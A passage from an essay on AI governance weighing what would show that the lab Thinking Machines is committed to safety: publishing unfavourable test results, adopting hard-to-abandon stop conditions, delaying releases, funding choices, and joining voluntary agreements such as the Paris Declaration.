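Omission from an index does not imply a bad grade, because the organisations that compile these indexes can assess only so many companies and naturally begin with larger or older ones. But the lab has faced less organised comparison than its main competitors, so the public has to rely more on what it chooses to disclose.

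### What a committed lab would do differently

Several acts would reveal more than another technical post because an indifferent lab would be reluctant to imitate them.

**Publishing unfavourable safety results.** The lab could report that a model did worse than its rivals on a test of resistance to fine-tuning attacks, or that it helped with more steps of a dangerous task than the previous version had. Such a result might drive customers away or attract regulators, so a lab indifferent to safety would prefer to leave it out. As a mild example, the published scores for Inkling show that Inkling-Small resisted adversarial requests less well than Inkling.

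The lab has shown some interest in unfavorable findings from outside researchers. In its call for safety research, Thinking Machines wrote that negative or impossibility results could help establish the limits of safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. But its right to approve grant recipients' publications makes the invitation less convincing.

People who download Inkling can test its safeguards and publish the results without asking the lab. The lab therefore faces more scrutiny than a company with closed weights, but that scrutiny comes too late to prevent the release. Developers with weak safeguards also publish their weights, so doing so isn't reliable evidence that a lab is committed to safety.

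**Adopting stop conditions that are hard to abandon**

In its July policy, Thinking Machines promised only to publish stop conditions later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has written a template safety policy that companies whose systems are not yet hazardous could start from. A company that adopts it promises to test for hazardous abilities during development and before and after deployment. The company also promises to put strong protections in place before its models develop such abilities, including security that can stop sophisticated thieves from stealing the weights.

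That last promise would require Thinking Machines to stop publishing the weights of any model that became hazardous, because protecting weights from theft is pointless if anyone can download them. The promise would restrict the lab very little while its models remain well behind the frontier. But a lab that meant to publish whatever it built would be reluctant to make it, so adopting it early would be some evidence that Thinking Machines does not intend to do that.

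A written promise is weak evidence if the company can easily withdraw it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Thinking Machines could make its own conditions harder to abandon by setting the thresholds before testing, having an outside body confirm the results, and agreeing to a public notice period before any change.

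**Delaying a profitable release.** Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Fortune (2025) that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to rush products out before a competitor does. A delay is therefore evidence of safety commitment if the company makes it because of a safety concern and loses customers as a result. The lab's short delays in publishing weights are only weak evidence, because people who want the model in the meantime have to use it through Tinker, so the lab may lose little revenue or even gain some. Postponing hosted access because of a test result would be stronger evidence, since the lab would lose more revenue.

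The lab could give others the power to object by letting its outside testers publish their own reports, including disagreements with its conclusions. It could also name a person who can stop a release and whom the chief executive can't simply overrule or dismiss for doing so. Murati reportedly controls the board, so she would be giving up power she now holds. A chief executive indifferent to safety would have little reason to accept such a limit unless investors or the law required it.

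How a lab spends money can also show its priorities. In 2026 Thinking Machines offered grants of $100,000, plus $25,000 in Tinker credits, for research on interaction between people and AI, according to the funding directory Granted AI. Its safety grants are smaller, at up to $50,000, and consist entirely of credits. Credits probably cost the lab less than their listed price and get researchers using its product, so a cash grant for safety work on any company's models would be a clearer sacrifice. The lab gave no total budget for the safety grants, so these figures don't show which subject receives more money overall.

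### Voluntary commitments

Thinking Machines does not appear to have joined any of the main voluntary safety agreements of 2026. The six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published in September, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The lab also told EU authorities that it had not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

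Thinking Machines is also not among the companies that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. The signatories commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to supporting independent evaluation where appropriate. They also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards and recognise the benefits of open-weight development. Thinking Machines discussed much the same problem in its July policy.

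The Paris signatories included smaller companies such as Synthesia and Black Forest Labs, so the declaration was not only for the largest developers. It is unclear whether Thinking Machines was invited. Its absence is weak evidence in any case, because signing would have required little of it. The declaration sets no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

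Schulman has gone further than the company. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. In a comment published with the statement, Schulman said he would like labs to begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government is involved. His signature doesn't bind Thinking Machines, but as its chief scientist he is in a good position to propose that it be the first lab to start this work.
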